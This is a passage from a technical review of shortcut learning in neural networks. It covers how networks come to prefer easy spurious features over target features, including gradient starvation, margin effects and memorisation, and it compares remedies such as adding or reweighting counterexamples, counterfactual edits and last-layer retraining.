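Here $s_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$ multiplied by its $\mu$. The sign depends only on the bracket in the numerator, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the network is more sensitive to an 85% reliable shortcut than to a 90% reliable target once the shortcut's amplification is 24% greater. A 60% reliable shortcut needs about five times the target's amplification.

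These figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because the theorem assumes infinite width, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and lets the spread of the data around each centre become very small. With a very small spread, both features are almost perfectly reliable, whatever their $\mu$. Because the features tie in the first eight derivatives, the theorem shows the direction of the bias but not that it is large. The experiments are better evidence of its size.

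### Which feature leads early in training

Early training is easier to analyse because a network at that stage behaves almost like a linear model. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied a two-layer network in which each input is the sum of a target feature, a shortcut feature and noise. They prove that each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to

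$$\text{(squared size of the feature)} \times \text{(its net correlation with the label)}$$

Size enters twice because a larger feature both produces a larger gradient for its weights and has more effect on the output through them. The net correlation of a shortcut is the share of examples in which it goes with the label minus the share in which it goes with the opposite label. If the classes are balanced and counterexamples of both kinds are equally common, with a total rate of $p$, the target leads when

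$$(1-2p)\,R < 1$$

where $R$ is the squared size of the shortcut divided by that of the target. The following table gives the counterexample rate above which the target leads.

| Shortcut's squared size relative to the target's | Rate above which the target leads early |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 45% |

If the shortcut is smaller than the target, the model relies more on the target, even when trained on confounded data. This agrees with the two-factor hypothesis. The Redwood researchers also compared squared sizes in their algebra for linear probes.

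The theorem predicts the rate of counterexamples needed for the target to lead early in training, so adding ordinary examples without adding counterexamples would favour the shortcut. It does not predict which feature the model will finally prefer. At a rate of 1%, the shortcut would lead early if its squared size were just 3% greater than the target's, yet many models in the MSGS experiments ended up preferring the target at rates of 1% or less. Unless pretraining had already made the target at least as prominent as the shortcut, these models must have overcome an early preference for the shortcut.

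*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) shows this separation between early and final learning in a very simple task. The target had 50 or 500 possible values and always determined the label, while the shortcut had two values and was sometimes wrong. Chiang trained linear networks on a continuous supply of new examples until they classified every possible input correctly. The table gives the average number of training steps for a one-layer network.

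| Shortcut is wrong | 50 target values | 500 target values |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the time | 3,680 | 11,127 |
| 10% | 2,664 | 7,912 |
| 25% | 1,420 | 4,321 |
| 50% | 306 | 576 |

The networks often stalled at the accuracy the shortcut alone would give. They always learned the target eventually, but with 500 target values they took 19 times as long when the shortcut was 96% reliable as when it was useless.

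Yang and colleagues also analysed a later stage of early training, when noise matters more. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variability divided by its size. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the target's, the target contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose correct value is 1 or −1, apart from error terms that shrink as the training set grows. This result assumes that the share of counterexamples falls towards zero as the training set grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share such as 1%.

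Correlation alone also doesn't show which combinations of features the training set contains. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) shows that two training sets with the same correlation can lead to different behaviour on new examples. By the paper's formula, a set with 25% counterexamples of one kind has the same correlation, 0.58, as a set with 21% split equally between both kinds. But the first set contains only three of the four possible feature combinations. In the paper's tests, standard neural networks tended to classify an unseen combination by its overall similarity to training examples, instead of applying one feature as a rule. This fits the earlier results, in which networks trained on only one kind of counterexample made errors on the other kind.

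### Gradient starvation

A feature learned early can keep its lead because learning it leaves much less gradient for learning another. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If that probability is $q$, the gradient with respect to the label's score, before scores are converted to probabilities, has size $1-q$. This gradient is therefore 50 times as large for an example at 50% as for one at 99%. Once the shortcut lets the network classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples provide little gradient for learning the target.

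The term gradient starvation comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. For two slightly coupled features, they prove that the stronger starves the weaker in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. Hermann and colleagues object that the 2020 paper's definition of strength mixes reliability with availability, so it can't show which of the two leads a network to favour a feature.

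A rough calculation shows how counterexamples limit starvation. Suppose a network follows a calibrated shortcut, a share $p$ of its examples are counterexamples of both kinds in equal numbers, and the target is equally prominent in every example. Ordinary examples then push towards the target with a strength of $p$, and counterexamples with a strength of $1-p$. The average push is $2p(1-p)$, compared with one half at the start of training, so the fraction that remains is

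$$4p(1-p)$$

The remaining push is 36% at a counterexample rate of 10%, about 4% at 1%, and 0.4% at 0.1%. Half of it comes from the counterexamples, however rare they are. On confounded data, the push keeps shrinking towards zero as the network becomes more confident.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this extreme case in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with pairs of images stacked vertically. The top image was the shortcut, the bottom image was the target, and both always agreed with the label. The researchers measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before the answer from a simple classifier on its representation stops changing. After training, they blanked out the top image.

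| Shortcut (depth) | Target (depth) | Accuracy from the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
| Photos of vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |

Networks trained with an easy shortcut performed no better than chance when given only the target. Blanking the top image can't explain this failure, since networks trained with the harder shortcut still scored at least 98% after the same change. The target was learnable in both cases, so this is strong evidence that whether a network learns a feature depends on its difficulty relative to the shortcut, although it doesn't show how many counterexamples would have changed the result.

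Pezeshki and colleagues tested starvation more directly by penalising large outputs, a method called spectral decoupling. The penalty keeps the network's predictions from becoming very confident, so examples that the shortcut already fits keep providing a gradient. On coloured digits whose colour correlation reversed at test time, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network with the penalty had still learned colour, and did just as badly as the ordinary network when colour was the only cue. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour.

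The low accuracy without the penalty is weaker evidence of starvation. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape was only 75% reliable in training, while colour was about 85% reliable. Even an optimal classifier would have followed colour when the two disagreed. The researchers also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. The experiment shows that the data contained useful information about shape that ordinary training didn't use well, but it doesn't show that starvation caused the whole failure.

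More recent evidence suggests where in a network the target feature is lost. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of image classifiers on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, then compared the resulting errors. No single group of layers was responsible. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing features useful on clean data. This is roughly what starvation would produce, since the later layers receive little gradient signal to build a harder feature when an easy one is already available. But the comparison is with a network trained on clean data, so a "forgotten" feature may be one that the network trained with the shortcut never learned.

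### Memorising the counterexamples that remain

Gradient starvation makes the remaining counterexamples more important because they are the ones with large errors. A small network can reduce those errors only by finding a rule that covers the counterexamples, while a large network can also memorise them.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training networks to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. They gave rare groups more weight in training and varied the network's width. The narrowest network couldn't fit all its training data, and it misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to classify every training image correctly did better on average, but their error in the worst group exceeded 60%. Blond men were the rarest group and had the highest error. The results were similar for birds and backgrounds, where the lowest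 worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

In simulated data, however, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did better on the worst group when they removed the shortcut, or when examples that agreed with it were no more common than those that contradicted it. They suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. They also prove that under certain conditions, when fewer than about one in 2,000 examples contradict a nearly noiseless shortcut, a sufficiently large linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Under the same conditions, a model without the capacity to memorise examples can keep that error below a quarter.

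The target in that analysis is noisy. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour with a target that predicted every label perfectly. Their linear model reached a training loss of about one billionth but still depended more on the shortcut than on the target. It used the shortcut for most examples and overfitted the rest.

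They explain this by the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example when every example is classified correctly. On data that a linear model can fit perfectly, gradient descent with cross-entropy approaches the solution with the largest margin. That solution also uses the smallest weights that can classify every example with at least a fixed level of confidence. A feature that is ten times larger needs a weight a tenth as large to have the same effect. Relying on a large shortcut feature and memorising a few exceptions can therefore take smaller weights than relying on a small target feature that predicts every label correctly.

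A 2026 analysis disputes that this preference for large margins is the only major cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples. A direction in the data that belongs to a large cluster usually has a large eigenvalue, which makes the network learn it faster. It can also have more influence after training has finished. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight for a cluster is, apart from its sign,

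$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is its distance from the origin, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that two shortcut clusters each hold 45% of the examples, two counterexample clusters each hold 5%, and all four are at distance 1. With a variance of 0.25, the weights are 0.64 for the large clusters and 0.17 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98.

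The rate therefore matters at the end of training because of the spread of the examples. For this reason, Lim and colleagues criticise the theorem of Hermann and colleagues for assuming a small spread. They also prove that if spectral decoupling's penalty becomes strong enough, the decision boundary approaches the one for squared error, which still favours the shortcut. Removing the preference for large margins therefore doesn't always stop the model from favouring shortcuts.

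Their result is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias. The formula gives the best linear fit to the data, whereas Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond what an optimal classifier would show. A network may rely on a shortcut because it helps predict the labels, because training favours it, or both.

Lim and colleagues also found that shortcut labels matched the leading directions of a pretrained ResNet-18 better than the true labels did. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions. The result shows that the network had learned something its kernel favoured, but it would be more convincing if they had specified the shortcut before training.

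### Noise and batch size

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that randomness affects which feature a model relies on. Adding random noise to images of coloured digits increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Reducing the batch size, the number of examples used for each update, lowered the bias.

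The effect of noise has a fairly simple explanation. A network learns quickly along the leading directions of its data, and noise blurs those directions. In the researchers' model, if a feature has strength $\beta$ and the noise has strength $\sigma$, the squared overlap between the feature and the direction found in the noisy data is

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

when $\beta$ is larger than $\sigma$, and close to zero otherwise. A shortcut four times as strong as the noise keeps 94% of the overlap, while a target only 1.2 times as strong keeps 31%. The same noise therefore harms the weaker feature much more.

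Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size by treating each training example as a player in a game. An example can push the network towards the target or the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Once most examples push one way, the others get a higher payoff by pushing the same way, so the game has two stable outcomes. In their analysis, updates computed from all the data at once favour the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches helps the network move to the target.

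This explanation rests on strong assumptions, including that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that each example selects one of two fixed directions. The experiment with coloured digits is more persuasive than the game, but it covers only one simple dataset. Still, it suggests that a threshold rate measured with one batch size may not hold for another.

### Comparison with the compression account

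The gradient and compression accounts explain much of the same evidence. Both predict that an easy shortcut beats a hard target when counterexamples are few, and that more counterexamples favour the target. Learning speed matters in both, since Marty and colleagues derive description lengths from learning curves. Their predictions differ when something other than the data changes.

| Change | Gradient account | Compression account |
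|---|---|---|
| More updates on the same data | The target may catch up, unless the network memorises the counterexamples | No effect once learning has finished |
| More ordinary examples, same number of updates | The target gets less of the gradient | The target becomes slightly more attractive |
| Smaller batches | The preferred feature may change | The formula has no term for batch size |
| A limit on confidence | The target gets more of the gradient | The choice changes only if the description lengths do |

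The rate and the number of counterexamples seem to be conflicting explanations partly because their effects depend on how long training lasts. The starvation calculation shows that each update pushes towards the target with a strength of roughly $2p$ when the counterexample rate $p$ is small. Over a full pass through $N$ examples, this adds up to roughly $2pN$, or twice the number of counterexamples. So the rate matters if researchers fix the number of updates, but the number of counterexamples matters if they fix the number of passes. The Redwood finding that the number matters is therefore compatible with both accounts, as long as larger training sets also received more updates.

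One useful experiment would keep the counterexample rate at 1% and vary the training set size and the number of updates independently. If the number of updates alone determined when a network adopted the target, that would favour an explanation based on learning speed. If networks trained on small sets never adopted the target, however long they trained, that would fit both the compression account and memorisation. Repeating the experiment with wider networks would help separate these two explanations. Memorisation predicts more reliance on the shortcut as width grows. The compression account predicts this only if the description lengths, remeasured at each width, change by the right amount.

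Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs, could provide a cleaner test. Starvation is an interaction between features, whereas the compression account predicts a network's choice from measurements of each feature alone. Researchers could measure the description lengths of colour and shape separately, with and without the penalty, and then train networks on both features together. If the penalty made networks switch from colour to shape at a much smaller training set size, but the separate measurements predicted no such change, competition for the gradient would have to be part of the explanation.

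## Trials of adding or reweighting counterexamples

If a network keeps a shortcut because too few training examples contradict it, the obvious remedy is to add counterexamples or give more weight to existing ones. This often worked in the controlled experiments. Natural datasets are harder to correct because they contain many shortcuts at once, and nobody can write down the target feature as a simple rule.

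### Adding sentence pairs to MNLI

Min and colleagues generated their subject-object swaps, or inversions, automatically from MNLI sentences. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled every pair as "does not follow". That label is sometimes wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too.

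Accuracy rose on sentences that contradict the shortcut but fell on sentences that agree with it. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs that test word overlap.

| Pairs added | Hypothesis does not follow | Hypothesis follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 96% |
| 101 | 46% | 93% |
| 405 | 71% | 77% |
| 1,215 | 73% | 77% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, so the usual test would have revealed neither the gain nor the loss. Average accuracy across the two columns rose from 62% to 75%, a much smaller improvement than in the first column alone.

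Some of the change was real learning. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on sentences with relative clauses, a construction absent from the added pairs, rose from 33% to 83% where the hypothesis does not follow and fell only from 99% to 89% where it does. On passive sentences, BERT mostly just answered "follows" less often. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 13% where the hypothesis does not follow but fell from 100% to 67% where it does, so its average accuracy fell. In the number-sequence experiments, counterexamples could also make performance worse before improving it.

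The benefit barely extended to two related shortcuts. One is to accept any hypothesis that appears word for word in the premise, such as "The scientist shouted" for the premise "The managers near the scientist shouted". Accuracy on pairs of this kind where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise rose from 5% to 23%. The other is to accept any hypothesis that is a complete clause of the premise. Accuracy on the corresponding pairs rose from 13% to 18%.

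The kind of pair mattered more than the number. Tripling the added pairs from 405 to 1,215 gained only two points. When Min and colleagues kept MNLI's original premise and inverted only the hypothesis, 1,215 pairs raised accuracy to only 44% on cases where the hypothesis does not follow. A mixture of inversions and passives did better on balance. With 405 mixed pairs, BERT scored 64% on those cases and 92% on cases where the hypothesis does follow. Some of the passives in the mixture are labeled "follows", which probably stopped BERT from treating overlap as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

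### Edits that change the label

Templates cover only the constructions someone thought of. A more general method is to ask people to change an example as little as possible so that its correct label changes, which produces counterfactually augmented data. Every word the editor leaves unchanged then occurs with both labels, so it stops predicting either, and one edit can weaken many shortcuts that nobody has identified.

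Any part of the target feature that the editor leaves unchanged also ends up occurring with both labels. In an example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), the premise describes a lady's two children eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children are eating something, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now occurs with both labels, although changing it to "three" would also have changed the label.

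A linear model makes the problem precise. Suppose a feature averages $\mu$ when the label is +1 and $-\mu$ when it is −1. The average of label times feature is then $\mu$ in the original examples. An edit that flips the label but leaves this feature alone gives an average of $-\mu$. In equal numbers, the two cancel:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-\mu) = 0$$

The same calculation applies to a shortcut and to an unedited part of the target. Joshi and He prove that if the edits change too small a part of the target, the model can be worse than one trained without edits.

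They found the same problem in practice when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples from SNLI, an older inference dataset similar to MNLI. In one version all the examples were ordinary, and in each of the others half were edits of a single type.

| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75% | 75% | 69% |
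| Edits that insert words | 79% | 68% | 55% |
| Edits that replace words | 69% | 80% | 66% |

Training on each type of edit improved performance on test edits of the same type but worsened it on the other types. Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where training on edits that replaced words improved performance on all five types of test edit.

When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. But edited data worked better than ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples, apparently because further edits repeated the same few types while further ordinary examples added new ones.

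The edits also strengthened some shortcuts. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction, and the edited data linked negation to contradiction more strongly than the original data did. Models trained on edited data scored 56% on MNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis that does not contradict the premise, compared with 63% for models trained on ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and "follows". Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow.

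### Rebalancing thousands of words

Reweighting avoids the quirks of new text because it uses only existing examples. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, applied it to thousands of words at once. In SNLI, for instance, 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. They looked for a weight $q_i$ for each example that would make every word equally common with each of the $K$ labels:

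$$\sum_{i:\; w \in x_i,\; y_i = y} q_i \;=\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i:\; w \in x_i} q_i \qquad \text{for every word } w \text{ and label } y$$

No set of weights met all these conditions exactly, so the researchers minimised the remaining imbalance. The table shows the average gap between how often a label occurs with a word and how often it should, for single words and for pairs of adjacent words. The QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and the QQP task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

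| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data. To detect bias, they took the words most strongly tied to each label and compared accuracy on test examples that had a word's usual label with accuracy on examples that had a different label. On SNLI and QQP, models were still more accurate on examples with the usual label, with $p$-values of at most about 0.00001. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and absent afterwards. Small LSTMs trained from scratch remained biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only source of the bias.

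Reweighting may have moved the problem from single words to word pairs, as the last two columns suggest, so that a model can learn from the pairs what it no longer learns from the words. Another possible explanation is that reweighting doesn't make the examples more varied. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of its 13 unusual examples would need about 360 times the weight of a usual one, and a large network can fit those examples by memorising 13 sentences.

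Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. Their experiments only partly test this, because much of the imbalance remained after reweighting. On SNLI, the average gap for single words fell by less than a third, and reweighted QQP was still slightly less balanced than the original QNLI. The $p$-values measure the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias, so they don't show how much reweighting reduced it.

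### When the label partly depends on the shortcut

Perfect balance would not, and should not, make a model ignore every shortcut. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap, which helps determine whether a hypothesis follows from its premise, with a feature that is irrelevant to the label. They created the irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses and arranging for 90% of those pairs to be neutral, meaning that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis.

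They balanced the data by discarding examples until each shortcut no longer predicted the label, fine-tuned RoBERTa, and tested how easily a linear probe could extract the shortcut from the fine-tuned model. They measured this as compression, the length of the uncoded labels divided by the labels' description length, so a higher value means a feature is easier to extract. Balancing lowered compression from 48 to 10 for "!!" but hardly changed it for word overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6.

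Balancing therefore weakened only the irrelevant shortcut, "!!", in the representation, and the probe still detected it with 97.7% accuracy. Word overlap remained in the representation because the label partly depends on it.

This also limits what balanced data can teach. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, and the models did poorly on pairs with low overlap, particularly when the hypothesis followed from the premise. A model can learn that "the whole week" means "the entire week" without learning that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold. When the researchers split pairs by the presence of "!!" instead of by overlap, models trained on one group did about equally well on the other. For a shortcut like overlap, developers need varied examples of how it combines with its context, which equal label counts don't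 guarantee.

### Correcting a network after training

If evidence added before training turns out to be too little, the full training run has to be repeated. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small amount of evidence could correct a network that had already learned a shortcut. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint 4×4-pixel patch in the corner of every automobile image. To measure reliance on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test images from the other classes. This changed the network's answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the network had seen the patch.

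They next trained the network for five more passes on 50 chosen images, alongside 5,000 ordinary training images in each pass. About half of the 50 showed other objects with the patch (shortcut-only examples), and the rest showed automobiles without it (target-only examples). A control network received the same 50 images with no patch on any of them.

| Chosen images | Fall in sensitivity, counterexamples | Fall in sensitivity, control |
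|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

With 50 images, sensitivity fell from 33.5% to about 10%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48% to 81%. The control also contained automobiles without the patch, so the difference of nearly 15 points from the control comes from about 25 shortcut-only images. The same training did no evident harm to a network that had never learned the shortcut.

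These numbers are small, but the conditions were favourable. Zhang and colleagues had planted the patch themselves, so they could make perfect counterexamples. The network had also trained on clean images before it saw any patches, so it had already learned what automobiles look like and probably needed only to use that knowledge again. Even so, 200 images did not completely remove the shortcut.

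### Retraining only the last layer

If a trained network already represents the target feature, correcting the network may not require changing most of its weights. Earlier methods for known shortcuts retrained the whole network. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) sorts training examples into groups by label and shortcut, and puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely counterexamples, and gives them more weight when training a second network.

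Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a much cheaper method:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the ordinary way.
2. Take a separate set of examples and balance it, so that every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
3. Discard the network's last layer, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of the final representation.
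4. Fit a new last layer on the balanced set, keeping all other weights fixed.

With labels of +1 and −1, the last step is a logistic regression with a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\left(w\cdot h(x_i)+b\right)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the fixed representation of example $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are the new weights. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes weights to exactly zero, so the new layer can drop features that don't help on balanced data.

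The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 (5%) are counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Where it needs shortcut labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
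| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | balanced set and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Group DRO was still slightly better at recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs (88.9% versus 88.3%) and better on MNLI with negation as the shortcut (77.7% versus 74.7%).

The balanced set works best if it comes from held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training images, presumably because the network had already fitted the few counterexamples among them. According to Delzer and Bender, the retraining set in these experiments was a quarter the size of the original training set, so the method saves computation more than it saves data.

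Retraining the last layer can work only if the representation contains the target feature, because a new last layer can only recombine what the earlier layers provide. The earlier layers clearly provided it on Waterbirds, where a network trained with no counterexamples scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned most of the features it uses to recognise birds before it was exposed to the shortcut.

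Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the target. When the lower images were photographs of cars and trucks and the data contained no counterexamples, training a new last layer did not recover the target well. With 1% counterexamples, the new last layer predicted the target nearly as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. This fits the earlier calculation of gradient starvation, in which even rare counterexamples preserve some of the gradient for learning the target. A few counterexamples in the first stage of training can therefore help even if the network's answers don't yet reflect them.

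When clothing was the target, a new last layer could recover it even after the network had been trained on confounded data. Murali and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar stacked images could not classify clothing from the lower half alone. Together, these results suggest that a network can represent a feature and still perform at chance when it has to rely on that feature.

Retraining the last layer has clear limits on harder problems. Image classifiers tend to go by texture when it conflicts with shape, and a standard network followed shape in only 21% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Tsoy and Konstantinov found in 2025 that no single group of layers is responsible for shortcut errors, which also suggests that the last layer is often not the only problem.

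In a 2026 comparison of correction methods, Delzer and Bender used small image datasets with very strong shortcuts, like those a hospital might have. They point out that the rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 examples and 1% are counterexamples, split equally between two kinds. Each rare group then has five examples, so a set balanced across all four groups has only 20, which may be too few to represent the groups well.

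### When the shortcut is unknown

Most of these methods require someone to name the shortcut and label examples for it. Just Train Twice avoids this in training by using a network's errors to find counterexamples, but it still needs labelled groups for tuning. Its list of errors also doesn't identify the shortcut.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search. Their system, UNMASK, shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels and prompts it for recurring surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never". The system runs the code on the training set, keeps patterns associated with a label, and checks the association again on examples it set aside.

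A classifier doesn't necessarily use every association in the data. UNMASK therefore checks whether the classifier still favours a pattern's usual label on examples where the pattern appears with a different one. If so, it removes the pattern by rewriting, as in the earlier test on BERT, and measures the effect. The check matters because on a sentiment task UNMASK found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used, and correcting for them did not help.

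The surviving patterns then define the groups for last-layer retraining. In CivilComments, a classifier has to recognise toxic comments and can wrongly rely on mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on this dataset, the same as Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with groups labelled by hand. On HANS, it improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points. The method can only find shortcuts that a language model proposes and can express as code, so it works better for shortcuts based on individual words than for those based on tone or subject matter.

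For images, developers can use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which produces a heatmap for each image showing which regions influenced the model's answer, then groups similar heatmaps. A person who looks at the groups may notice, for example, that one consists of images the model classified by a watermark. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or counterexamples were very rare.

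The most consistent method in the comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need group labels. It uses an image generator to alter each training image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, which can be a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the prediction becomes "smiling" because a watermark became bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the altered image joins the training set as a new counterexample. The method can therefore work even on confounded data, but it depends on a good image generator and a teacher that doesn't use the same shortcut.

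Without a teacher, the method takes fewer resources but is less certain to help. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer and trains the network to give the same answer from the rest. This improved accuracy on several unusual versions of ImageNet, by 18 percentage points in one case. The training encourages a network to use more cues, but not necessarily the right ones. If the hidden part is a swan's head and the rest is mostly water, the network could learn to rely more on the water.

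Developers also need counterexamples to tell whether a correction has worked. Delzer and Bender found that validation data with very few counterexamples was unreliable for choosing between methods and settings. With five examples in a group, one error changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is more than the difference between ordinary training and the best method on Waterbirds. Someone who can collect only a few dozen counterexamples should therefore probably keep a good share of them for testing.

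## Trials of changing how easy features are to extract

Developers can try to make the target feature easier to extract, or the shortcut harder, instead of adding counterexamples. If the two-factor hypothesis is right, the model should then need fewer counterexamples. Trials of this strategy also help show whether extractability causes a model to use a feature, which the correlations found by Lovering and colleagues could not establish.

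Experiments on constructed data give fairly strong evidence of a causal effect. When Hermann and colleagues amplified a feature without changing how often it was right, networks relied on it more. When the Redwood researchers made the losing feature of a text more extreme, the margin in fine-tuning moved by 6.7 nats if the two features were nearly tied, but by only 2.2 nats if one was much stronger. Neither study measured description lengths before and after the change, so the results show that prominence matters but not that description length is the right measure of it.

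### Pretraining and intermediate training

A more practical way to make the target feature easier to extract is to train the model on other data first. In the MSGS experiments, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples. However, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) find in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases in that data.

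Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on altered test data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary test data predicts. The prediction is based on models trained from scratch, for which accuracy on ordinary data closely predicts accuracy on altered data. One experiment measured the effective robustness of pretrained models using tinted images. Half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while the other half and all the test images had random tints. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness. They had a lot when only the test images were tinted, so that the models had to handle something new.

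A theorem about logistic regression suggests why. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at the weights

$$\hat{w} = w_{\text{data}} + w_{\text{init}}^{\perp}$$

where $w_{\text{data}}$ depends only on the training data and $w_{\text{init}}^{\perp}$ is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input. Pretraining supplies the initial weights, so it affects only directions in which the training inputs don't vary.

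The theorem is compatible with the MSGS results and predicts some of them. Suppose each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the initial weights are $a$ on the target and $b$ on the shortcut. In confounded data, the two features are always equal, so the inputs never vary in the direction that separates them. The trained model's score for a shortcut-only example is then $b-a$. The correct answer is negative, so the model is right only if pretraining gave the target the larger weight. Pretraining therefore determines which feature the model uses when there are no counterexamples.

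Counterexamples add the missing direction, so if the loss still has a minimum, the initial weights don't affect where training eventually converges, however rare the counterexamples are. But when counterexamples are rare, training moves slowly in that direction and may stop before the data have overridden the initial weights.

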